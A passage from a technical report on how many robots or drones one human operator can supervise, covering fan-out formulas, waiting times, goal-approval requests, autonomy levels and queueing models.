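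*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes how a simulation can separate the two times. The player directs robots that carry keys to locks, and during each interaction estimates how long that robot will work unaided. Afterwards, the player can't watch the robots continuously and sees only projected paths and countdown timers based on those estimates. In the simpler version, the robots travel in straight lines at a known speed, so the software can calculate how long each one will actually work unaided. It also counts the active robots every second, which gives a measured fan-out to compare with the predictions. A later version adds walls, traffic and queues of tasks. If the player interrupts a robot in that version, the software has to estimate how much longer the robot would have kept going.

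*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams*, a 2025 follow-up, confirmed the new model's advantage in a different test domain with more uncertainty. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) concludes from three experiments that the number of robots a person can handle depends on how well the person's pattern of attention matches what the robots can do, as well as on the robots' autonomy. The evidence comes from one research group and its own simulations, but it is consistent with what Olsen and Wood saw on their videotapes twenty years earlier.

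The example robot illustrates both kinds of mismatch, using simple arithmetic rather than the model of Perkins and colleagues. If the operator believes that each robot can run for only 120 seconds and always returns by then, each one takes 30 seconds of the operator's time out of every 150. The operator can then manage five robots instead of ten, although the robots are as capable as before. If the operator is overconfident and leaves each of ten robots for 420 seconds, each one works for 270 seconds, stands idle for 150 and then gets its 30 seconds of attention. On average, six of the ten are working, compared with nine if the operator had judged the time correctly.

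### Distrust and approval requests

How early a person intervenes depends partly on experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised one simulated robot as it explored four tunnel systems. Everyone saw the same recorded run, which led to a point where the robot got stuck, and could intervene once by giving it a waypoint. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who knew the robot's behaviour better and gave it more time to recover on its own. The robot behaved identically until someone intervened, so the difference in timing came from the people. Only five participants were experienced, and nobody had a second robot to supervise.

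The robots in these experiments never asked permission to change goals, and people who distrusted them mostly doubted their driving. Distrust of a robot's judgement could plausibly have the same effect. An operator who suspects that a survey drone will follow the wrong vehicle will check on it early, however well it flies, and each check leaves less time for the other robots.

A consent rule might help here, because the operator has one less reason to watch a drone that can't switch goals without permission. But the rule also puts every proposal in front of the operator, including the bad ones. After the drone has asked twice to follow a passing tractor, the operator may start to doubt its other decisions and check on it between requests. Better software would not end these extra checks until the operator had seen enough good proposals to trust the drone.

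A request that stops the robot until the operator answers ends a period of activity, just as a rock does for the simple robot. If a robot has to stop and ask every two minutes, the operator has to come back every two minutes, even if they trust it completely and would happily leave it alone for an hour.

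## Waiting time and the number of vehicles an operator can handle

A robot that stops to ask permission may have to wait for the answer, but the simple fan-out formula has no term for waiting. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list the assumptions that let the formula leave it out:

1. Robots ask for help one at a time and get it at once, so no queue forms.
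2. The operator is never idle while a robot needs help.
3. The operator always attends to the robot that needs it.

They point out that these assumptions can't hold, because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. However quickly an operator switches between problems, some will have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula and measured how long simulated aircraft waited for their operators.

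### Three kinds of waiting

A wait begins when a robot's performance drops below the acceptable level. Cummings and Mitchell classify waits by what the operator is doing while the robot waits.

- In an interaction wait, the operator is dealing with the robot but hasn't solved its problem yet. An aircraft might circle while the operator works out a new route for it.
- In a queue wait, the operator is busy with another robot.
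- In a lost-awareness wait, the operator hasn't realised that the robot needs anything.

One delay can include all three. Suppose the survey drone stops and asks to search a different valley. If the operator takes 20 seconds to notice the request, 15 to finish with another robot and 25 to decide, the drone waits for a minute.

Interaction waits are short and frequent when a person steers a robot directly. They can be much longer when the operator has to give an aircraft a new mission, which takes little manual effort but a lot of thought. Answering a request to change goals is more like giving a new mission. The operator also spends part of the wait remembering what the robot was doing. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure this part separately, because mouse movements showed when an operator selected an aircraft but not when the operator had understood its situation.

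The third kind of wait depends on situation awareness, which researchers usually divide into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator might miss a drone's message, read it but not understand that the drone has stopped, or understand that but not foresee that the drone will miss its deadline. A heavy workload can reduce awareness by giving the operator too much to attend to, but a light one can also reduce it through boredom and complacency, so giving the operator less to do won't reliably shorten these waits.

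### The revised formula

Cummings and Mitchell's version of the formula adds two of the waits to interaction time:

fan-out = NT / (IT + queue wait + lost-awareness wait) + 1

The interaction wait is already part of IT, so adding it again would count it twice.

Suppose that whenever one of the example robots needs attention, it spends 30 seconds unnoticed and another 30 in the queue. Its fan-out then falls from ten to 270 / (30 + 30 + 30) + 1, or four, even though the robot and the interface are the same.

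Waiting also changes which improvements are worth making. The next table shows the example robot with 60 seconds of waiting added to each interaction.

| Change to the example robot | Fan-out, simple formula | Fan-out with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 |
| Interaction time cut to 15 s | 19 | 4.6 |
| Neglect time doubled to 540 s | 19 | 7 |
| Operator notices every robot at once | 10 | 5.5 |

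A faster interface now helps very little, because the interaction is only a third of the 90 seconds in the denominator. Prompt noticing, which the simple formula takes for granted, is worth more. (In practice, shorter interactions would also shorten the queue, so the table somewhat understates the benefit of the faster interface.)

Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as a more cautious upper limit, not a prediction of exactly how many vehicles a person can control. But adding the two waits together counts some of the operator's work twice. During a queue wait, the operator is helping another robot, and the formula has already counted that work as the other robot's interaction time. Time is lost to the whole team only when the operator is idle and unaware that a robot has stopped. If we count only the 30 unnoticed seconds, the example robot's fan-out is 5.5 instead of four.

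The waits also depend on how many robots there are. A single robot never queues behind another, so a figure for queueing time applies only to a particular team size. With the average times from Crandall and Cummings' maze experiment, the revised formula gives an upper limit of 1.6 to 1.8 robots for every team size, but the real fan-out was at least four.

The revised formula also treats all waiting as lost capacity, whereas Mau counted how many robots a person can manage if the robots are allowed to wait. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how much waiting reduces capacity than for deciding how many robots to buy.

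Nehme and Cummings think both versions lack a more basic measure needed for that decision, which is how well the whole mission goes. They describe a related model that adds the cost of missed targets to the cost of operating the aircraft to find the team size with the lowest total. With too few aircraft, the team misses too many targets. Beyond a certain point, extra aircraft add more in operating costs than they save by reducing missed targets.

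### Twelve operators with four aircraft each

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulator where each participant supervised four aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes. Participants had to revise the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, to arm and fire the weapons within a 30-second window at each target.

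The twelve participants were mostly students, officer cadets and serving officers. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operational experience with drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven replanning events and one with 13. These events included new targets appearing and faults that forced an aircraft to return home.

Three people used each of four versions of the decision support:

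- The "manual" version listed the schedule in a table.
- The "passive" version showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline.
- The "active" version also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and recommended delaying particular targets.
- The "super active" version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

None of these is management by consent. In their longer report on the same experiment, Mitchell and colleagues explain that they left it out because it was so similar to the versions on either side of it. The results therefore apply only indirectly to approval requests, since no aircraft requested approval and waited for it.

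The researchers reconstructed each session from software logs, screenshots and an observer's notes. The table gives the average total per session for each kind of wait, and its share of all waiting in the quieter and busier sessions. The interaction shares are the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Kind of wait | Average per session (s) | Share, 7 events | Share, 13 events |
|---|---|---|---|
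| Interaction | 81.5 | 32% | 17% |
| Queue | 35.0 | 5% | 11% |
| Lost awareness | 263.7 | 63% | 72% |

These are totals for half an hour, so they can't be used in the formula with a 30-second interaction. On average, at least one aircraft was waiting during 346 seconds of the session, about a fifth of the time. Lost-awareness waits were less frequent than the other two kinds, but each lasted much longer. They ranged from 10 seconds in one session to almost 14 minutes in another.

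When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits for the busier sessions, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. The same reductions would lower the example robot's fan-out from ten to between 3.3 and 6.4.

### How much of the waiting was lost awareness

The large share for lost awareness partly reflects how the researchers sorted the waits. Mitchell and colleagues generally counted a wait as interaction if the operator was attending to that aircraft, and as queueing if the operator was busy with another aircraft and then turned promptly to the waiting one. Everything else counted as lost awareness. An operator who knew an aircraft was circling but chose to ignore it could therefore have added to the lost-awareness total.

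The longer report also found a very strong negative correlation, −0.89, between lost-awareness waits and an operator's score. The correlation was −0.59 for queue waits, and weak and not statistically significant for interaction waits. But operators who missed a target lost the points for it and also had 30 seconds added to their total waiting time, so waiting time and score were bound to be somewhat related.

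Even with those reservations, operators did have lapses, some of which the simulator's alerts should have made hard to miss. Operators commonly forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling over its target, or flew one into a defended area without redirecting it. An aircraft sent a message in bold type when it was ready to arm or fire, and an alarm sounded when it came under attack. An approval request is also an on-screen message, perhaps with a sound. It may be easier to notice than a robot that has silently stopped, but this experiment gives little reason to assume that the operator will notice it at once.

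### Absorbed in the recommendations

The version with recommendations should have prevented queues. It searched the next 15 minutes for times when several aircraft would need the operator and suggested ways to spread out the work. *Reverse to Advance* proposes a similar remedy, staggering the robots' work so that fewer need help at once, but does not test it.

In the busier simulator sessions, the people who received recommendations did worst, with the longest queues and the most time that vehicles spent waiting because the operator had lost awareness of the situation. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, attribute this to operators fixating on perfecting the whole schedule. People with the plain table dealt with whatever was due next and performed about as well overall as those with the passive timeline.

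The mechanism for changing the schedule made the fixation worse. An operator who wanted to delay a target had to request the delay, wait five seconds for an answer and make no other such request in the meantime. If *t* is the number of seconds left before the deadline, the chance of success was:

P(approval) = 1 − e^(−t/450)

A request has about an 86% chance of success with 15 minutes to go but only 12% with one minute to go. Operators knew that early requests were more likely to succeed, but not by how much. They often kept asking until the last moment while other aircraft needed their attention. A successful request could also create a new conflict later in the schedule.

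The people with recommendations had some of the shortest interaction waits in the experiment. They dealt quickly with an aircraft in trouble once they turned to it, but they spent too much time on the schedule first. The simple formula would therefore not have shown this delay.

Averages over a whole session can also hide queueing. Most of the queueing in this group came from a few long queues late in the busier session, when several difficult changes arrived close together. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) later adapted the fan-out work into a dynamic model for predicting an operator's workload.

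Approval requests could absorb an operator in much the same way. If a drone proposes to leave its search area and follow a vehicle, the operator might start to reconsider how all the drones should divide the search while two other drones wait for routine help. A decision that should be quick then takes a long time, and measurements of how long people take to click "approve" may not include the extra time. Operators in the simulator could at least ignore a recommendation, which a consent rule would not allow.

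The evidence for this effect is thin, since only three people used the recommendations. In the busier sessions they had significantly more lost-awareness waiting than the three people with the veto-based version (p = 0.046), but the overall effect of decision support on this kind of wait was not significant. Their queue waits did not differ significantly from those of people with the plain table. Mitchell and colleagues also consider this the result most likely to depend on their design, which put no limit on how many busy periods it highlighted and didn't show how uncertain its predictions were. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee tested scheduling aids for drone operators in two further experiments, with mixed results. A better design might well avoid the fixation, but suggestions don't necessarily save attention just because they shorten individual interactions.

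### What the veto left for the operator to notice

The veto-based version had the best average scores and the least waiting. Its software armed and fired the weapons on schedule, so aircraft no longer circled over targets when an operator forgot to press a button. Predicted capacity still fell by 36% when waiting time was included.

The software could carry out the existing plan, but the operator still had to notice when events had made the plan obsolete. If a new threat appeared on an aircraft's route, for example, the operator had to see it and plan a way round. The veto therefore removed waits only for the actions it covered.

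Under a veto rule for goal changes, the example robots wouldn't stand idle waiting for permission, but they would still need routine attention, and the operator could still fail to notice that one had stopped.

Operators with the veto also failed several times to stop an attack on a target that headquarters had withdrawn. Operators made eight such mistakes across all four versions, seven of them in the busier sessions. Eight is too few to show that any version was more dangerous than another. But a veto protects against a bad decision only if the operator notices the decision in time, which requires the same awareness that operators so often lacked.

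### Whether awareness sets a fixed limit

Mitchell and colleagues saw some overloaded operators in the busier sessions cope in two ways. One operator lost track of where an aircraft should go, tried several wrong routes and then gave up on it. That aircraft circled over one target for more than seven minutes and missed the three others on its route, while two of the remaining aircraft kept closely to their plans. Another operator left an aircraft circling for nearly five minutes, then tried to rescue its mission while managing the other three, and missed targets with several of them. Once this operator stopped pursuing targets with the first aircraft, performance with the others improved dramatically. Both operators were responsible for four aircraft, but at that point neither could handle more than three.

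Mitchell and colleagues conclude from the lapses in awareness that the number of vehicles one person can supervise will always have an upper limit, however autonomous the vehicles become. They reason that automation can shorten interactions and queues but can't remove the need to keep track of events.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Every participant had four aircraft, so the results don't show whether lapses would have been shorter with two or longer with eight. The revised formula doesn't imply a fixed limit either. If the example robot's waits stayed at 60 seconds while its neglect time kept growing, fan-out would keep growing too. Fan-out has a ceiling only if operators overlook robots more often or for longer as the team expands.

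That seems likely, because a larger team gives the operator more to keep track of. Commanding robots in groups reduces the number of separate interactions, and Perkins found grouping necessary for high performance with large teams. But it also made individual robots harder to observe and direct. An operator who thinks of twelve drones as three groups could easily overlook a drone that has stopped to ask a question.

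The exact percentages are even less certain than the general argument. Cummings and Mitchell warn that twelve people are too few to support broad conclusions. They also advise caution in applying the results elsewhere, because the number of unexpected events alone changed them so much. The participants were also far from expert, and Mitchell and colleagues expected more training and a better interface to reduce lost-awareness waits, though they thought those waits would remain the largest kind. The range of 36% to 67% therefore applies to this simulator and these operators, and a designer with different robots would have to measure the waits again.

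The way operators coped with overload may matter more for robots that need approval. In the simulator, a neglected aircraft could at least continue to its next target until it needed another command. An operator who neglects a robot also stops answering its requests, and if a request is blocking, the robot will do nothing until the operator returns.

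## What a goal-change request costs the operator

An operator can click "approve" in about a second, but the click is a small part of what a request costs. Suppose the survey drone asks to leave its search area and follow a vehicle while the operator is planning a route for another drone. To deal with the request, the operator has to:

1. Notice it. Until then the request takes none of the operator's attention, but a blocked drone is already losing time.
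2. Leave the current task. The operator can finish the other drone's route first, which prolongs the wait, or break off and try to remember where they were.
3. Recover the drone's situation, including where it is, how much of the area it has covered and what it has seen.
4. Judge the proposed goal against the mission and against what the other robots are doing.
5. Answer.
6. Return to the half-planned route and pick up the thread.

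*A Framework for Supporting Teamwork between Humans and Autonomous Systems* (DeKoven and Murphy) describes similar demands on people who command several vehicles at once. They must shift their attention quickly, understand what is happening and what needs doing, and then resume their earlier task. These are design requirements drawn from earlier research on teamwork and dialogue, so the paper gives no timings for them.

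For the example robot, suppose that one request takes 20 seconds of attention, divided as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Operator's attention (s) |
|---|---|
| Notice the request | 0 |
| Leave the current task | 2 |
| Recover the robot's situation | 6 |
| Judge the goal | 8 |
| Answer | 1 |
| Return to the earlier task | 3 |

On these figures, a faster button could save at most one of the 20 seconds. Olsen and Wood found something similar for ordinary commands, where entering the command was a minor part of the interaction. If the request arrives when the operator is between tasks, the operator spends no time leaving a task and returning to it, and the total falls to 15 seconds.

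### What interruptions do to performance

In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) studied people who had to keep switching between a mission and requests to review new plans. Twenty-nine operators each ran three 15-minute simulated missions in which a mixed team of vehicles searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. When the software had a plan it rated better than the current one, a button lit up green and an alert sounded. The operator could then open a screen that compared the two plans.

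Each session started with a prompt every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators could change the interval with an on-screen dial or turn the prompts off, and they used the dial in 62% of sessions. They found the fewest targets and tracked targets for the least time in the sessions that started with 30-second intervals.

The data don't support the explanation that operators spent too much time reviewing plans. The starting interval made no significant difference to how often operators opened the comparison screen or to their utilisation, the share of time in which an operator is busy with a task. An alert may hinder operators even when they don't act on it. Clare and colleagues counted operators as busy while they did specific things such as identifying targets, sending messages or comparing plans, so someone who had just heard an alert and was trying to remember which target they had been looking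 for might not have counted as busy.

If that explanation is right and the alerts hurt performance, operators who set longer intervals should have performed better, but the average interval over a session did not correlate with any measure of performance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a rapid start hurts performance than that the alerts are the cause.

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports an earlier experiment with the same simulator, in which operators could not adjust the prompts. Rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole team perform worse, but operators who ignored the prompts and kept replanning at their own pace also increased their workload and limited the vehicles' performance. In the later experiment, operators who started with prompts every 120 seconds tended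 to shorten the interval, and Clare and colleagues suggest that they may have been bored.

In both experiments, the vehicles kept following the last approved plan while the operator decided, so none of the losses came from vehicles stopping to wait. A robot that stops until it gets an answer would lose working time as well.

### Why a goal can take longer to judge than a route

How much the operator has to judge depends on what the robot is asking. *When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) describes a robot that asks about its route. It has to cross a map with enemies and obstacles to reach a fixed destination. Before it sets off, the operator chooses how it should travel by mixing three adverbs ("quickly", "stealthily" and "efficiently"), each with its own colour on the screen.

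As the world changes, the robot's planner can produce a new path in under two seconds. The robot can prompt the operator at regular intervals, when its current path no longer matches the chosen mixture, or when a better path goes round the obstacles a different way. The operator sees the old path as a dashed line and the new one as a solid line, and approves or rejects the change. Shaikh and Goodrich distinguish four situations:

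- The old path no longer fits what the operator wanted, but the new one does.
- Both fit, but they follow different routes.
- Both fit, and they differ only by a small margin.
- Neither fits.

In most of these cases the operator can answer by looking at the two paths. The software has already scored both for distance, exposure to the enemy and fuel, and the operator decided at the start how much each factor matters.

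When the survey drone proposes to follow a vehicle, the operator has no agreed scale for comparing the vehicle with the unphotographed part of the search area. The operator has to remember the reason for the survey and consider whether it still holds. Another drone might be able to finish the survey, or might already be following the same vehicle. If three drones propose to follow the vehicle, each proposal could be sensible by itself, but approving all three would wreck the survey. The operator therefore has more to check in a larger team, even if each robot asks no more often.

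Cummings, How and colleagues note in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that software can allocate resources in seconds when a person would need minutes or hours. Their planner could divide ten tasks among four vehicles in less than a second. An approval request is a much smaller job, since the operator only has to assess one proposal. But an operator who asks whether the proposed drone is the right one to send has started to redo the allocation by hand.

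Their system avoids some of that work by having the operator decide which tasks belong in the plan and letting the vehicles work out among themselves which of them does each one. The operator would then decide whether a drone should follow the vehicle, without needing to compare the drones' positions and fuel.

In the same experiment, people who guided the planner improved the team's performance by up to 50%, but they made no significant difference to tasks that needed rapid, precise calculation. An operator who can answer only a limited number of questions should therefore probably prioritize those about goals and drop those about routes.

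A request to choose between two paths could take a while to answer if neither fits, because the operator has to rethink what they want. A goal change can also be easy to decide, as when a drone asks to abandon its survey because its battery is nearly empty. The claim that goal changes take longer is an inference from how much the operator has to compare, so a designer would still need to time both kinds of request.

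### Which goals need permission

*Whose Goal is it anyway?* (Baxter and Richards, 2010) directly examines goal approval, using a system developed at QinetiQ, a British defence research company, in which an operator approved goals proposed by teams of unmanned aircraft. QinetiQ had already tested this kind of control in flight. FlightGlobal's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial* describes flights in which the pilot of a modified Tornado fighter directed three simulated aircraft and a former airliner standing in for an unmanned combat aircraft. The pilot sent the team into an area, and the team organised its own search and attack against simulated moving targets.

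Baxter and Richards distinguish three kinds of goal, which the survey drone can illustrate:

- A user-specified goal comes from the operator, such as surveying the search area.
- A user-delegated goal comes from the system, under authority that the operator has handed over. The operator might have told the drone to look out for vehicles and propose to follow any that leave.
- A system-internal goal serves the system's own working, such as staying within radio range.

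An operator who had to approve every goal the system generated would do little else, but some of those goals do need approval. In the missions that Cummings, How and colleagues designed, the vehicles scheduled their own refuelling and decided when to revisit a target without asking anyone. The software also created a task to attack each hostile target that the team was tracking, but a vehicle could release a weapon only after the operator had confirmed that the target was hostile and approved the attack.

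Designers therefore need a separate setting for authority. The QinetiQ system used PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks), a six-level scale that British researchers had developed for fast-jet pilots. Taylor, Brown and Dickson describe it in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*.

| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded (0) | Nothing | Everything |
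| At Call (1) | Gives advice if the pilot asks for it | Keeps full authority |
| Advisory (2) | Gives advice | Accepts the advice or not |
| In Support (3) | Gives advice, and acts if authorised | Authorises the action |
| Direct Support (4) | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Can revoke the action |
| Automatic (5) | Acts with full autonomy | Can interrupt |

In Support is management by consent, and Direct Support is management by exception. (The numbers don't match those on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.)

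The pilot sets a level for each task, usually before the flight, and agrees on the conditions under which it may change. Taylor and colleagues call these agreements contracts. In one demonstration, the release of chaff, which confuses enemy radar, was Automatic by default. In some circumstances, such as when less than 30% of the chaff was left, it could drop to Direct Support, Advisory or Commanded, but not to In Support, so the computer would never wait for permission to release chaff.

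The operator of the survey drones could make similar contracts. A drone with a low battery might fly home without asking, but have to ask before following a vehicle. The number of requests then depends on which goals the operator has placed at In Support and on how often the drones generate new goals.

Contracts can also cover an operator who can't answer. Taylor and colleagues considered disoriented pilots who lose track of the aircraft's attitude. If the pilot knows that something is wrong and is struggling to recover, their proposal moves ground-collision avoidance from In Support to Direct Support, so the aircraft acts unless the pilot stops it. A robot that stopped waiting for a busy operator would also switch from asking for consent to acting unless stopped, but in the proposal the pilot has agreed to the switch in advance and knows what triggers it. The proposal was a worked scenario,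 so it doesn't show how pilots would react in flight.

### What happened when the aircraft asked

When a goal needed permission, the QinetiQ system blocked it and sent the operator a request. A timeout limited how long the request could stay open. The system's plans also allowed time for the operator to respond. For example, if a drone had to reach a valley by noon and the flight took ten minutes, allowing two minutes for the response would mean sending the request by 11:48.

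Allowing time for the operator's answer is sensible, because a plan that assumes an instant answer will be late whenever the operator is busy. But the designer has to choose the allowance before anyone knows how busy the operator will be. If it is too short, the plan fails, and if it is too long, the aircraft asks before it has much evidence that the goal is worth pursuing.

In the trials, Baxter and Richards found that operators felt pressured to answer. Operators rejected goals they were unsure about, then were annoyed when the system did not propose them again. They were also frustrated while the system paused for their decisions.

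When unsure operators reject a goal, they often mean "not yet" or "I can't tell from this". Rejection seems cautious to them because the aircraft then continues with a goal that somebody has already approved. The system could not distinguish these answers from firm refusals, so it treated them as final. The third answer in DARPA's plan, an instruction to collect more data, would have suited these operators better, although each postponed decision leads to another request later.

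Rejecting a request can also take more time than it seems to. The operator has spent time understanding the request while the robot waited, and the robot still has no new goal. If smoke has covered a drone's search area and the operator rejects its request to search the next valley, the drone has nothing to do until the operator comes back and gives it a goal from scratch. Pressure can also lead operators to approve goals they haven't properly checked.

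Letting the aircraft keep working while they wait for an answer would remove the pause, but operators would probably still feel some frustration. In the earlier of the two plan-review experiments, the vehicles never stopped to wait, yet about 35% of participants said the automated planner frustrated them.

Baxter and Richards describe operators' reactions but give no numbers, such as how many operators rejected goals because they were unsure or how long a typical decision took. Their account shows how an approval system can go wrong, but not how much attention each request takes.

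### Sending the evidence with the request

The redesign addressed the operators' uncertainty by sending them the evidence they needed to decide. For the survey drone, that might mean a picture of the vehicle, the drone's reason for thinking the vehicle is important, how much of the survey remains, and how much time is left before the vehicle disappears. Without this evidence, the operator has to search maps and video for the same facts while the request is open. A drone built on goal-driven autonomy already has some of this evidence, because it formed the proposed goal from an observation and an explanation.

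The idea has a history at QinetiQ. In *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations*, White (2001) argued that how an operator and an unmanned combat aircraft share decisions determines what information they must exchange and how to present it. White wanted the operator to be a partner in decisions, not "a command source and an information sink".

PACT also links the level of autonomy to the information the pilot needs. At Automatic, the pilot needs little more than a warning if something fails. At In Support, the pilot needs advice beforehand, feedback on the action and an alert if it fails. A designer who moves a goal from Automatic to In Support therefore has to provide that advice and feedback as well as a yes-or-no button.

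The operator has to read whatever evidence the robot sends, so more isn't always better. DeKoven and Murphy point out that team members also have to know what to leave out to avoid overwhelming each other. The robot's choice of evidence could also be one-sided. A sharp picture of a fleeing vehicle is a strong case for following it, but the drone has no equally striking picture of the ground it would leave unsurveyed. An operator who sees only the case for the new goal may decide faster without making a better decision.

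### Adding approvals to the fan-out formula

The published formulas for fan-out have no separate term for approvals. This report extends Olsen and Goodrich's formula to include one, but nobody has tested the extension. All the numbers for the example robot are illustrative.

Let A be the average attention that approval requests take in each of a robot's cycles, from leaving the previous task to returning to it. Suppose that the requests are blocking and don't change the neglect time. The cycle then lasts NT + IT + A seconds, of which the operator has to supply IT + A:

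fan-out = (NT + IT + A) / (IT + A) = 1 + NT / (IT + A)

With one 20-second request per cycle, the example robot's fan-out falls from 10 to 320 / 50, or 6.4. The robot drives and navigates as well as before, but the operator now has to spend 50 seconds instead of 30 to get 270 seconds of work out of it.

A is an average, so it depends on both how long requests are and how often they occur. A 40-second request in every other cycle also gives an average of 20 seconds. The next table varies the length and frequency, starting from the invented division of the 20 seconds.

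| Requests from the example robot | A (s) | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| One 20-second request every five cycles | 4 | 8.9 |
| A route query each cycle, with 3 s of judging | 15 | 7.0 |
| A goal request each cycle, with 8 s of judging | 20 | 6.4 |
| The same, with evidence that cuts recovery from 6 s to 2 s | 16 | 6.9 |
| A goal request each cycle, with 24 s of judging | 36 | 5.1 |

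The second and fourth rows differ only in how often the robot's goals change. Under a consent rule, a fivefold rise in goal changes, like the one in Aha's simulated wingmen, would therefore reduce the example robot's fan-out from 8.9 to 6.4.

Fan-out is slightly lower if requests don't block the robot. The robot keeps working while the operator considers its proposal, which shortens its cycle to 300 seconds and gives a fan-out of 300 / 50, or six. Each robot needs routine attention sooner, so the operator can handle fewer of them, but each gets more done, so the lower fan-out is not a reason to prefer blocking. At full load, an average of 5.4 robots are working in either case, because each 50 seconds of attention still yields 270 seconds of work. With a team of four, which leaves the operator some spare time, a robot would work for at most 84% of its cycle if requests block it and at most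 90% if they don't.

Like the original, the formula leaves out the time that a request spends unnoticed or in a queue.

### When approvals pay for themselves

So far every request has been extra work, but one that proposes a goal can also replace some of the operator's routine work. Of the 30 seconds of attention the example robot needs, the operator might spend 5 checking its condition and 25 choosing its next destination and entering the command. If the robot proposes a good next goal, the operator can skip those 25 seconds.

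The operator then spends 5 seconds on the routine check and 20 on the request, 25 in all. Fan-out becomes 295 / 25, or 11.8, which is higher than when the robot never asked for anything. Crandall and Cummings' suggestion that robots create their own goals could therefore raise fan-out even when robots must ask before changing goals.

If S is the routine attention that an accepted proposal saves, the general formula is:

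fan-out = 1 + NT / (IT + A − S)

A rejected proposal saves no time because the operator still has to think of a goal. If operators reject a share *r* of the proposals, the average saving is (1 − *r*) × S. When each request takes 20 seconds and each accepted proposal saves 25 seconds, the example robot's fan-out is 11.8 if the operator accepts every proposal, 10 if the operator rejects one in five, and 8.7 if the operator rejects two in five.

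Being unsure therefore wasted operators' time in the QinetiQ trials, as well as annoying them, whenever they rejected a goal they would have accepted with better information. Evidence can be worth sending even if it takes time to read. Suppose evidence lengthens each request from 20 seconds to 22 but reduces rejections from 40% to 10%. The operator's average attention per cycle falls from 35 seconds to 29.5, and fan-out rises from 8.7 to about 10.2.

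The calculation assumes that the robot's neglect time stays the same. An approved goal might keep the robot usefully busy for longer than its old one would have, which could also make up for the time the operator spends on the request. If a 20-second request saved no routine work, the example robot would have to run for 450 seconds instead of 270 to keep its fan-out at ten.

If neglect time doesn't change, approvals lower fan-out only when they take more of the operator's attention than they save, that is, when A is greater than (1 − *r*) × S. For the example robot, a 20-second request must save the operator at least 20 seconds of other work on average, including requests the operator denies, to avoid lowering fan-out.

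## How an approval queue grows and where it collapses

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how long a request waits for the operator. In *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (Mobility Engineering, 2014), US Navy researchers treat tasks as customers in a network of queues, and the operator, software and vehicles as the servers. In an approval queue, the requests are the customers and the operator is the server.

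A robot that stops until it gets an answer can have only one request in the queue, but a robot that keeps working can add more. The difference matters a lot once the operator falls behind, so the two cases need different models.

The calculations below are illustrations that apply standard queueing formulas to the invented robot. Unless otherwise stated, they assume that running times and answering times are exponentially distributed, so about 63% of times are shorter than average and about 5% are more than three times the average.

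### Requests that stop the robot

A robot that makes a blocking request stops until the operator answers. This works like what queueing theorists call the machine-repair queue, in which a mechanic looks after *N* machines in a factory. Each machine runs until it breaks down, waits for the mechanic, and runs again once it is fixed.

Suppose the example robot's 30 seconds of attention cover whatever it stopped for, including any request. If no robot ever has to wait, each one completes a cycle every 300 seconds, so the team needs *N*/300 restarts per second. The operator can provide at most one restart every 30 seconds. These two rates are equal when *N* is ten. In general, the crossover comes at:

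*N* = (running time + service time) / service time

Under the fan-out formula, output depends mainly on the number of robots when there are fewer than ten, and mainly on how fast the operator can restart them when there are more than ten.

The change is gradual because the robots stop at random. If *r* is the service time divided by the running time (here 1/9), the operator's utilisation *u* is:

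*u* = 1 − 1 / Σ [*N*! / (*N* − *n*)!] × *r*ⁿ, summed from *n* = 0 to *N*

The fraction after the minus sign is the chance that every robot is running and the operator is idle. An operator who is busy for a share *u* of the time restarts a robot every 30/*u* seconds on average, so each of the *N* robots is restarted every 30*N*/*u* seconds on average. Subtracting the 270 seconds of running time leaves the mean response time, measured from a robot's stop to its restart and including the operator's 30 seconds of attention.

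| Robots | Utilisation | Mean response (s) | Robots stopped | Robots running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 46 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 71% | 68 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 83% | 91 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 189 | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 330 | 11.0 | 9.0 |

If ten robots stopped in perfect rotation, the operator would never be idle and nine robots would always be running. In the queue, the operator is idle 17% of the time and only 7.5 robots are running on average.

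Going from ten robots to twenty adds only 1.5 running robots and 8.5 stopped ones. The number running levels off at nine because the operator restarts at most one robot every 30 seconds and each then runs for 270 seconds. This is wasteful, but output doesn't collapse, because a stopped robot sends no more requests. The queue can therefore never be longer than the team, and the operator always has a robot to put back to work.

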